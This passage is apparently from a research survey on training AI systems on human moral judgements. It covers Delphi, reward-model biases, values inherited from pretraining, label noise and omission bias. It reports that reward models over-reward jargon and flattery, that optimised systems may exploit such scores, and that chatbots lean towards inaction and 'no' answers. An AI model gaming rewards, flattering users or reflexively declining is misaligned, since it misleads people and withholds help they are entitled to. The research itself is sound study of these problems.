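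The predictions matched that verdict about 60% of the time on average. The same language models matched it about 30% of the time when asked directly, which is below the 33% expected from guessing randomly among three answers. One of these models often failed to give any of the three permitted answers, and the largest averaged around 45%. The comparison also favours the new method because the models asked directly had learned nothing from these participants. The researchers left out two scenarios at a time when fitting the weights, but they seem to have drawn the groups and the list of details from all fifty scenarios about an action, so the held-out scenarios were not entirely new.

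A readable detail can still be wrong. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. About 17 people judged it, and 59% supported the farmer. The method put the scenario in the right group, partly based on a list of details that included "armed attacker". The scenario doesn't describe the stranger as armed or attacking anyone. Some participants may have assumed he was, or the phrase may refer to the farmer, but a reader who trusted the list would picture a different scenario from the one people judged.

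Researchers can also look inside the model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses a tool that separates a reward model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. One feature responded to text about privacy, respect and responsible communication, and another to calculations and programming. GPT-4o wrote these descriptions after reading texts that activated the features, so they are another model's interpretation of what the reward model learned.

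It is more convincing to change a feature and see whether the output changes. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked in 14 language models for five broad moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They found a pattern of internal activity for each concern, and these patterns also helped to distinguish Reddit posts by the concerns people had seen in them. Strengthening or weakening a pattern shifted the models' moral answers predictably. However, the patterns were already there after pretraining, so they don't show what training on judgements adds. Knowing that a model represents loyalty and fairness also isn't enough to predict which it will favour when they conflict.

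### Different rules with the same predictions

A rule that predicts judgements well may not be the one that produced them. Findeis and colleagues say that the principles in their study correlate with people's choices but may not have influenced them, and that several different lists of principles may explain the same choices equally well.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, examined this problem by fitting several kinds of model to each participant's choices in the kidney data that Boerstler and colleagues had collected. A model that multiplies each feature by a fixed weight predicted 90% of choices in one study and 89% in the other. A model that can also learn thresholds, such as treating one dependant the same as three, predicted 90% in both. These scores don't show which model is closer to how the participants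 decided.

To test whether either model could recover a known rule, the researchers simulated people who followed one. One simulated person gave a point each to the patient who would gain more years of life, any patient with dependants and any patient who had waited more than six years, with some random variation added. The model with thresholds predicted 76% of this person's choices and recovered the steps in the rule. The model with fixed weights missed the steps but still predicted 74%.

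The two models would give different answers when choosing between two patients who differ only in having one dependant or four. The invented person would be indifferent, but a model that gives every dependant the same weight would choose the patient with four. Such pairs are too rare in a random sample to affect the score much. With real participants, there is no known rule to check the answer against. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), which draws on people's accounts of how they would allocate kidneys, warns that a model can be easy to interpret without deciding as people do.

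The final readable model of the Moral Machine has the same problem. Among its 211 weights, a man has 0.339 and a dog 0.333, because a separate rule that people come before animals accounts for most of the difference between them. Read without that rule, the two weights would wrongly suggest that people value dogs about as much as men. Agrawal and colleagues also fitted a model without the rule, which gave a man 0.692 and a dog 0.152 and predicted only one percentage point fewer choices. Both models favour people over dogs, the first mostly through a rule and the second by giving people a higher value. Their success at predicting choices is little evidence of which method, if either, people use.

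A rule can match a trained model's verdicts without being how the model reaches them. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a small network on Moral Machine data, which predicted 77% of held-out choices. They then gave each character a score based on the network's choices and added up the scores on each side. This rule matched the network's verdicts 92% of the time. They could also read the rule's verdict from 45 of the 256 neurons in one part of the network, with about 95% accuracy.

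Switching off those 45 neurons reduced the network's match with the rule by only 1.2 percentage points. If the network relied mainly on them to follow the rule, the match should have fallen much further. A larger fall was possible, because always giving the most common answer would match the rule only 78% of the time. The 45 neurons did contribute something, since switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. Other parts of the network may contain copies of the same calculation, or the network may produce its answers in another way that usually gives the same result.

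## Do models respond to what people respond to, or to surface cues?

A model and a group of people can give the same verdict on every case in a test while following different rules. The difference shows only in cases the test leaves out.

### Many rules, one set of verdicts

Suppose researchers collect judgements of people who ride off on a neighbour's bicycle. Whenever the neighbour has given permission, the story happens to use the word "borrowed", and whenever the neighbour hasn't, it uses "took". People approve if there is permission and disapprove if there isn't. At least four rules fit these judgements:

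| Story | Permission needed | The word "borrowed" needed | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed it with permission | fine | fine | fine | fine |
| Took it without permission | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Borrowed it without asking | wrong | fine | wrong | fine |
| Took it with permission | fine | wrong | wrong | fine |

The collection, including its held-out cases, contains only stories like those in the top two rows. All four rules therefore score 100% on the held-out cases, and adding more such stories, however many, would not distinguish between the rules. A single judgement of someone who borrowed the bicycle without asking would rule out two of the four.

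The number of rules that fit people's judgements doubles with each story left unjudged. Ten yes-or-no details can combine into 1,024 stories. If people have judged 1,000 of them, each of the other 24 could still go either way, which leaves 2²⁴, or almost 17 million, rules that match every judgement. Most of these rules are absurd, and a model is unlikely to learn them. But the rule it does learn depends on its design and pretraining as well as on the judgements.

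Delphi, the model trained on everyday moral judgements, rated running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, point out that two opposed moral theories both predict this rating. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their consequences, thinks it is right to run over one person to save four. A deontologist, who thinks some actions are wrong whatever their consequences, may call both actions wrong and still think killing four people is worse.

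Few tests could tell such rules apart. The evaluations in the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed mostly use curated scenarios. These probably tend to describe good and bad actions in the usual words for them, as the bicycle stories do.

### A few changed words

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, re-examined a well-known case of high agreement between GPT-3.5 and people. In 2023 Danica Dillion, Niket Tandon, Yuling Gu and Kurt Gray had compared its ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's. The scenarios came from earlier psychology studies and ranged from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. The correlation was 0.95, and was similarly high for people of different ages and genders.

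A correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. If people rate four actions −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a model rates them −4, −2, 2 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1 although none of the ratings match. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two OpenAI models with 940 people on 60 situations. The correlations were high, but the ratings differed clearly in 52 of the situations, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The models tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral actions as better.

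Schröder and colleagues took 30 of the 464 scenarios and changed a few words in each, sometimes only one letter, so that the meaning changed but most of the text did not. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). They gave the same instructions to four models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Centaur, the version of Llama trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. These are some of the average ratings:

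| Change of wording | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Found an expensive briefcase and looked for its owner → its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

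GPT-4o-mini did react to the rats, but not enough to approve of the traps. Over all 30 pairs, every model changed its ratings less than people did, and every model's correlation with people fell sharply:

| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
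| Llama 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People's ratings of the new versions correlated at 0.54 with people's ratings of the originals. A program that ignored the changes and repeated people's old ratings would therefore have scored 0.54. The two OpenAI models did no better, and Llama and Centaur did only a little better. Centaur's extra training gave it no advantage over Llama here.

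The correlations of 0.99 were also easy to reach, because all 30 original actions are clearly good or clearly bad, with no average rating between −1.9 and 2.4. A program that gave every good action a 3 and every bad one a −3 would reach 0.99. The new wording moved many actions towards the middle of the scale, where sorting them into good and bad is not enough for such a high correlation, so part of the fall comes from a harder test. The small changes in the models' ratings are more direct evidence that the models missed what had changed.

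That evidence is weaker for Llama and Centaur. Their ratings of the old and new versions were more alike than people's, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a separate test, however, the new wording did affect these two models differently than it affected people.

Schröder and colleagues argue that language models generalise to text with similar words rather than to text with a similar meaning. Delphi approved of driving a friend to the airport but not in a stolen car, which is consistent with this argument. A model that reacts mainly to words could get this right because "stolen" signals something bad in almost any sentence. The words "key" and "shave" would not help such a model in this way, and "rightfully" would mislead it.

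### Were the new sentences too strange?

Some of the reworded scenarios are very odd. In one, someone "rescued a tree from an injured kitten", and in another, someone closes the elevator door on an elderly mosquito. A reader might also take "to shave him" for a misprint of "to shame him". To prevent this, Schröder and colleagues told both people and models that surprising words were not errors. Still, it is hard to say how the mosquito scenario should be judged.

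Dillion, who had led the 2023 study, tested the objection with new colleagues in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They asked 727 Americans to rate how moral and how confusing scenarios were. Participants gave the reworded scenarios an average confusion rating of 2.70, compared with 1.45 for the originals, and disagreed more about how moral the reworded ones were.

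Dillion and colleagues also ran the scenarios on four models, including GPT-5 from August 2025. On average, the models' ratings were 1.08 points further from people's on the reworded scenarios than on the originals. Allowing for confusion reduced this difference to 0.63 points, and also allowing for disagreement among people reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant. But there were only 30 pairs, and the margin of error runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the remaining difference could be zero or as large as the original one. As they acknowledge, people also disagree about cases that are hard rather than confusing, so adjusting for disagreement may hide some real failures by the models.

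Strangeness cannot explain every failure. Killing rats is ordinary, and a campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners is unusual but easy to understand. But people's ratings of that campaign varied widely, perhaps because some of them also missed the changed word.

Better evidence comes from a second set of scenarios, in which Dillion and colleagues rewrote 72 of the originals to change how much an action helps or harms, how vulnerable the other person is, or whether the action is intentional. People found the new versions only slightly more confusing than the originals. The models' correlations with people were 0.89 to 0.95 on the new versions, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 on the originals, and the average error rose by a statistically insignificant 0.08 points. So when the new scenario is clear, even older models usually respond to a change in meaning.

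This doesn't show that models follow it for the same reasons people do. Descriptions of more harmful actions usually contain more harmful-sounding words, so a model that reacts to those words will do well. A harder test would use clear sentences in which the verdict changes but the alarming or admirable words stay the same, as in the case of the prisoners.

The remaining errors were not trivial either. GPT-5's ratings had the highest correlation with people's, at 0.97, but their root-mean-square error was one point on the nine-point scale, compared with 0.75 for Qwen-3-32B, an open model. For comparison, the averages from two random halves of the human sample differed by only 0.23 points. GPT-5 was good at predicting which scenarios people would find confusing, but its confidence in its own ratings had no detectable relation to their accuracy. Researchers could therefore use it to find badly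 worded questions, but not to find which of its ratings were wrong.

Dillion and colleagues changed details that ought to matter, but Shaw and colleagues found that irrelevant details can also sway models. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that models favour inaction and answer "no" more often than "yes", so even the form of the question can matter.

### Which principles do Delphi's answers reflect?

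Researchers can also look for patterns across many verdicts. Fraser and colleagues did this by adapting standard morality questionnaires for Delphi. Because Delphi has only three labels, they turned most items into several statements and counted how often its answers supported each principle.

Delphi's answers gave more weight to individual autonomy than to religion or community, and more to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority or purity. They agreed with every item about treating all people's welfare as equally important, and with none about harming someone for the greater good. Earlier research had found similar priorities among young, educated and liberal Americans, the group from which most of Delphi's judges probably came. So training on narrow judgements can give a model a fairly consistent general outlook that nobody wrote down, although it is the outlook of a particular group.

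The outlook did not reliably predict Delphi's verdicts on particular cases. Delphi had rejected harming some people to help others, so Fraser and colleagues expected it to oppose diverting a runaway streetcar from five workers towards one, but it answered "It's ok". It did object to pushing a large man off a bridge to stop the streetcar, and it rejected the sacrifice in all eight of the other dilemmas they tried.

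Like many people, Delphi accepts pulling the switch but not pushing the man. At least three rules would give these two verdicts. Delphi might have learned people's objection to using someone's death as a means, or their objection to physical contact. Fraser and colleagues suggest that it may instead have reacted to "push him" as a more violent phrase than "pull the switch".

Surface cues explain other answers more easily. In earlier research, people who cared mainly about autonomy tended not to condemn acts that are disgusting but harm nobody, such as a family eating its dog after a car kills it. Delphi called all five such acts wrong, despite its apparent emphasis on autonomy. It also called 11 of 16 merely odd actions wrong, including putting ketchup on a chicken Caesar salad. People had rated these 0.2 on average on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4. Delphi's training data mixed moral rules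 with rules of etiquette, which may partly explain its answers.

Delphi also gave contradictory answers. It disagreed both that an action can never be wrong if it follows tradition and that such an action may be wrong, although one of these must be true. Fraser and colleagues averaged Delphi's answers over several wordings to reduce this problem. The principles they found are therefore tendencies in Delphi's answers, which depend partly on phrasing.

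### Similar rankings, different motives and thresholds

Two studies from September 2026 compared people with models newer than Delphi. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* uses a story about Dr Bauer, a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. Bauer either says nothing or tells the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups of people and five models rated Bauer's character and motives on six-point scales.

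Like people, the models generally rated Bauer's character higher if he or she reported the fraud, but their ratings of Bauer's motives differed from people's. When Bauer reported the fraud, people in the first group rated a sense of duty 2.55 points higher and hostility 0.66 points higher, while their rating for the wish to help others didn't change. Every model rated the wish to help higher, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points, and the models' ratings for hostility changed little or in no consistent direction.

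This difference matters for rule match only if it would change a verdict, as it might if Bauer turned out to want revenge. People who saw more hostility in Bauer tended to rate Bauer's character lower, and this link was weaker in four of the five models. But these are associations between ratings in the same questionnaire about one story, and nobody tested a version that made the revenge explicit.

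In the other study, *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found a difference in the verdicts themselves. They gave models the same questions that 150 people had answered about four pirates sharing ten items of treasure. In one question, all the treasure is worth $236 to you, and you get a trophy and a jacket worth $73. That is more than a quarter of the total ($59), so your share is "proportional". But if you would rather have another pirate's share, the division is not "envy-free". A weaker standard, the maximin share, requires only that you get at least as much as you could guarantee yourself by dividing the items into four piles and taking the worst one.

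The researchers counted a share as judged fair if the person or model called it acceptable or declined to swap it:

| Strictest standard the division was chosen to meet | People | DeepSeek-70B | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | 81% | 82% | 100% |
| Proportional | 66% | 58% | 47% |
| Maximin share | 46% | 42% | 1% |

All three put the standards in the same order, but GPT-5.6-Terra applied something close to a fixed rule, whereas people's acceptance declined gradually. The seven main models matched individual people's answers between 55% and 67% of the time. They did best on very small and very large shares, where people also agreed with one another. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent of the seven, matched 61% of answers, fewer than the much smaller Phi-4.

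Han and colleagues also used an AI judge to classify the written reasoning of three models. When asked whether a share was acceptable and shown only their own items, the models usually checked whether those items were worth a quarter of the total. When asked whether to swap, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. People judged 73% of shares fair when asked whether they were acceptable, but only 31% when offered a swap. Most models also judged fewer shares fair when offered a swap, but DeepSeek-R1's figure rose from 25% to 46%.

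To see whether training on human answers would help, the researchers fine-tuned Phi-4 on 1,190 of them and tested it on new scenarios. Phi-4 had mostly answered "No" when asked whether a share was acceptable. After training, it answered "Yes" every time it was given the full division of the treasure, so it no longer distinguished fair shares from unfair ones. Its agreement with people still rose from 27% to 80% in one version of the task, because most people had said yes. The same training made Gemma-3-27B worse at predicting whether people would swap, with agreement falling from 70% to 16% in one version.

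Han and colleagues think the dataset was too small, and they may be right. A small version of Delphi did well with only slightly more examples, but judging the pirates' shares takes arithmetic and people disagree about the answers, so a model may need many more examples to do better than giving the most common answer.

### Length, jargon and other cues in reward models

Surface cues can do more harm in a reward model, because developers train other systems to increase its score. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features of chatbot replies: length, list-like structure, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite replies to increase one feature at a time. Adding jargon, for example, turned a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Rewriting can change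 other things by accident, so GPT-4o then rewrote each new version without the added feature, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. For each feature, they tested 100 pairs and took the majority choice of three people on each.

Four reward models trained on the same public collection of comparisons disagreed with that majority in 39% of cases on average, and in more than half of the cases for jargon and vagueness. They also preferred the longer reply too often, about 60% of the time. Their strongest preference was for lists, which they chose about 90% of the time, but people liked the lists nearly as much, so a strong preference for a feature is not in itself a mistake.

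The training data contain a possible source of the preference for jargon. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two replies contained jargon, people had chosen that reply 54.4% of the time. Perhaps the replies with jargon were often better informed. If a Bradley–Terry model attributes this small advantage to the jargon itself, the increase in score is

$$\log\frac{0.544}{0.456} \approx 0.18$$

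Jargon adds little enough to a reply's score that most differences in quality outweigh it. But if two replies differ only in jargon, the one with jargon scores higher every time. A slight tendency in people's choices can therefore become a fixed preference in the model. A system trained to increase the score may then add jargon wherever it can, because it isn't penalised for doing so.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that, on the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices but 0.36 with the reward model's. General chatbots used as judges preferred the reply that agreed excessively with the user about 75–85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people. This bias is a risk for developers who use AI in place of human judges.

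### Values from pretraining

The language model that a reward model is built from can influence its scores on questions that the human comparisons don't settle. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten public reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary.

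In earlier work with this method, Christian and others compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Llama gave them to versions of "Freedom". The new study used 54 versions of the question and two established word lists. When the question was about the best thing, models built on Llama ranked words about achievement and independence higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing.

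To find out where this came from, the researchers compared the underlying language models directly. Their method uses a fact about reinforcement learning. In its usual form, which keeps the trained model fairly close to the original, the probability of answering question *x* with *y* becomes

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\, \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here *r* is the reward, β controls how strongly it changes the model, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

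$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each question}$$

This lets the researchers treat Llama as if it were Gemma after further training, and calculate which answers that imaginary training would have rewarded. They gave more weight to answers that at least one of the models was likely to give, since the ratio can be huge for nonsense that neither would produce. In the comparison of two small models, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 possible answers, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families. A matching difference in word probabilities already existed after pretraining, before any training to follow instructions.

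Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical comparisons and found that the difference appeared again and was "surprisingly durable". The bicycle example suggests that this happens because comparisons of chatbot replies rarely bear on whether love is greater than freedom. Many different scores therefore fit the comparisons equally well, and training does little to change the ones the model started with.

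The experiments show that some of a reward model's values come from its pretraining rather than from its judges. They don't show how often these inherited values change a verdict that matters, because one-word answers to such a vague question are very different from judgements of particular cases, and people would not agree on the best answer either.

### Which remedies worked?

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the reward models' biases by training them on contrasting pairs. They took comparisons in which neither reply had a certain feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing reply, and kept the same winner. A reward model that gives jargon too much credit may score the edited loser above the winner, and training then reduces that credit. After this training, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the results varied by feature:

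| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Excessive agreement with the user | +3.8 |
| List-like structure | +4.7 |

The models' scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The mixed results make sense because the new pairs always put the feature in the losing reply, so the models learn that the feature is bad rather than irrelevant. This helped with jargon and vagueness, which the models had favoured far more than people did, but overcorrected for lists, which the models had favoured about as much as people did. Asking people to judge the edited pairs would avoid this but cost more.

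Training on contrasting pairs can also remove a cue only if somebody suspects it first. Length and jargon are easy to notice in a chatbot's replies, but nobody has a complete list of the cues that might accompany moral judgements. The closest equivalent there would be a large collection of paired scenarios, each clear and differing from its partner in one detail, with human verdicts on both. Delphi benefited from training that included actions in context, which is modest evidence for this approach.

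Collecting more answers of the usual kind has worked less well. Centaur reacted to changed words about as poorly as the Llama model it started from, and Phi-4 learned to say "Yes". Clearer test questions removed much of the apparent failure that Schröder and colleagues found, but such questions improve the measurement without improving the model. For values that come from pretraining, Christian and colleagues recommend doing more alignment work during pretraining. They also point out that developers who choose a base model are choosing some of its values.

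## What happens when the judgements are noisy, biased or in conflict?

The remedies for surface cues use people's judgements as the standard a model should meet, but people make random errors, share some mistakes, and sometimes want different things. Collecting more judgements will help with the random errors, but it won't correct a mistake that most people make. Where people disagree about values, there may be no single verdict for the model to learn.

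### Random mistakes

Suppose each judge has a 60% chance of giving the right verdict on some question, where "right" means the verdict that judge would give without slipping. One judge is only slightly better than a coin toss. If 25 judges answer independently, the chance that at least 13 of them are right is

$$\sum_{k=13}^{25} \binom{25}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{25-k} \approx 0.85$$

With 101 judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

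Noise does more visible damage to the strength of a preference than to its direction. If a share *p* of people prefer one option and random slips reverse a share ε of all answers, researchers will record the preference as

$$q = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\,\varepsilon$$

If people prefer one option 90% of the time but slips reverse 20% of their answers, that option is chosen in 74% of the recorded answers (72% + 2%). It keeps its majority as long as slips reverse fewer than half of the answers. But at a 20% error rate, the gap between the two options' Bradley–Terry scores falls from 2.2 to about 1.

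When people are almost evenly split, noise means researchers need many more answers to tell which option most people prefer. If noise shrinks a 55% preference to 53%, for example, they would need about 1,100 answers instead of 400 to be fairly confident.

Uneven noise is worse because it can change what a model learns about priorities. Suppose 90% of people would condemn a lie in a short story, and 90% would condemn a broken promise in a long, confusing one. If mistakes reverse 40% of the answers about the long story, only 58% of people will appear to condemn the broken promise. A model trained on these answers would treat promises as much less important than honesty, even though people only found the story about the promise harder to follow.

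Few datasets contain 25 verdicts on each case. Training averages mostly across similar cases, so a thousand stories about lies told to spare someone's feelings can reveal a common pattern even if each has only one verdict. This works less well for rare cases, where an exception to the pattern and a judge's mistake may look the same.

### Models that outdo their judges

If noise averages out, a model might judge better than any of the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess, where skill is easy to measure. They trained programs to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, using only players below a certain rating. The programs saw the moves and the results, but not the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers then rated each program from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish.

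A program that picks each move as often as the players did cannot beat the best of them, because its expected result is an average of theirs. So the researchers lowered the program's "temperature", a setting that controls how often it picks less likely moves. At a temperature close to zero, the program nearly always plays the move it predicts players would choose most often. If nine players out of ten find the right move in each position, and a different one blunders each time, this works like a majority vote and avoids all the blunders.

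The program trained on players rated up to 1,000 reached a rating of about 1,450, and the one trained on players rated up to 1,300 reached about 1,500. Much of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the weaker program's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions.

The program trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that this group's moves varied less, and suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays like a 1,500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1,500 does not play like a 2,000 who makes random errors. Better players may miss the same things, and a majority vote cannot produce a move that hardly anyone finds. The researchers stress that their programs removed errors and did not discover solutions beyond those of human experts.

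Combining people with different strengths can also help. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can surpass its sources: removing random errors, selecting the right expert for each question, and generalising to new skills. In its experiments with simulated experts who had different areas of knowledge, several kinds of diversity in the data helped a model to surpass them.

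A system can do the same with moral judgements by giving the verdict its model rates most likely. But chess players agree on what counts as winning, while people may disagree about whether a lie is excusable. If 60% would excuse it and 40% would not, a system that always excuses it removes that disagreement along with the noise.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied judges that lack ability. At OpenAI, they trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a large model on correct answers to see how well it could have done. Their measure of success was the share of the gap that the student recovered:

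$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{small model}}{\text{large model with correct answers} - \text{small model}}$$

If the small model scores 60%, the student 70% and the large model with correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On 22 language benchmarks, some of them about ethics, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was comparable to GPT-2, a model from 2019. The student already had most of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, so it needed the labels mainly to identify the task. Predicting which ChatGPT reply people would prefer is much closer to learning people's values than most of these benchmarks are. Students trained to do this usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%.

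The students copied some of their teachers' errors, although larger students copied fewer. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a loss term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, the median share recovered on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. This is useful when there are correct answers to check against, but with values it would be hard to tell whether the student had corrected a human mistake or overridden a human preference.

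Human errors may also be easier to copy than a small model's. During pretraining, a model learns a lot about how people think, including the mistakes they make, but it is less likely to learn the particular mistakes of GPT-2. Burns and colleagues list this as one way their experiment may make the problem look easier than it is.

Later work has clarified when weak-to-strong training succeeds. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves limits on the student's performance, which come mainly from the teacher's quality and the training objective, and warns against training so long that the student fits the teacher's errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) has the student learn how much weight to give each of several weak teachers. The student usually gave the most weight to the best teacher, without any information about which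 one that was. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops a theory for reward learning in which the weak labels draw out features that the strong model already has.

Results on human preferences are mixed. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with eight billion parameters (the students) on labels from much smaller ones (the teachers). In one test, the student beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on new comparisons from the same collection, but by only 0.52 on another collection about harmlessness. Penalising the student for moving too far from its pretrained internal activity improved transfer. In one case, the student's advantage on a different collection rose from 0.60 to 4.41 points, though in another it still did worse than its teacher. Staying close to the pretrained model may also preserve values it picked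 up in pretraining, such as a preference for "Love" or "Freedom".

### Mistakes that most people share

"Each judge is right 60% of the time" can describe two very different situations. If every judge has a 60% chance of being right on every question, a majority of 25 does much better than one judge. If all the judges are right on the same 60% of questions, the majority is still right only 60% of the time. Pooling answers makes the result worse on a question where each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, because the majority of 25 is then right just 15% of the time.

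The same is true of graded judgements. Suppose people's ratings are on average *b* points too harsh, and individual ratings scatter around that average with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of the mean of *n* ratings is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With a shared bias *b* of 10 points and individual noise σ of 20, the typical error is about 22 points for one judge and 11 for 25 judges. Adding more judges never brings it below 10. Testing on held-out cases doesn't reveal the bias, because people with the same bias labelled them.

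To show that people share a mistake, researchers need a standard other than what most people say, such as consistency. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. Should they leave the call to help? Should they stay on the call rather than help? Anyone who answers "no" to both questions has contradicted themselves, whichever answer is right.

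Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, used such pairs to compare people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. They were looking partly for omission bias, a tendency to prefer doing nothing even when acting would be no worse. In the first of four studies, 285 people from a representative American sample and the four models answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide, and nine dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. The models favoured inaction in the moral dilemmas more strongly than people did.

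The models also seemed more altruistic than people, but only when altruism meant carrying on as before. According to 404 Media, the models chose the altruistic option more than 99% of the time in those cases, but about half the time when it meant acting, for example by quitting a job. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

A second study found that most of the models also tended to answer "no" regardless of what the question asked. A third study used everyday conflicts from Reddit. Rewording a question so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points. Simple imitation of people's inconsistency therefore doesn't explain the models' larger shifts.

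The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to look for the cause. Dolan reports that the version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases, while the pretrained version and Centaur, the version trained on people's choices, had neither. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases "likely arise" from fine-tuning models as chatbots, but in their summary of the paper's significance they claim only "some evidence".

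The caution seems right, because the comparison covers one family of models and doesn't show which part of chatbot fine-tuning was responsible. Fine-tuning can include demonstrations and safety rules as well as human comparisons. Centaur's result is evidence that training on human choices doesn't have to produce these biases. The biases may arise because people who judge a chatbot's replies reward cautious advice. They normally see one question at a time, and "no" may look sensible each time, so they may not notice that the answers conflict. Maier, one of the researchers, argues that ratings of replies are not enough to detect such biases and that developers should test for inconsistency directly.

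Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, ran a larger test with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car and it is suffering badly. A friend who knows how to kill it humanely waits for your instruction in one scenario, and in the other will go ahead unless you stop them. Someone who thinks the deer should die ought to answer "yes" to "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" and "no" to "Will you stop your friend?". Answering "no" to both favours inaction whatever happens to the deer, and answering "yes" to both favours action.

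| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | <1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |

Within each family of open models, the larger model favoured inaction less often. But a low rate of omission bias doesn't guarantee consistency, as Gemini-2.0-Flash shows. Averaged over the eight models in the main experiment, asking for step-by-step reasoning cut inaction in both versions from 30% to 14%, but raised action in both from 6% to 14%. Asking models to imagine the opposite default before answering raised omission bias to 57%.

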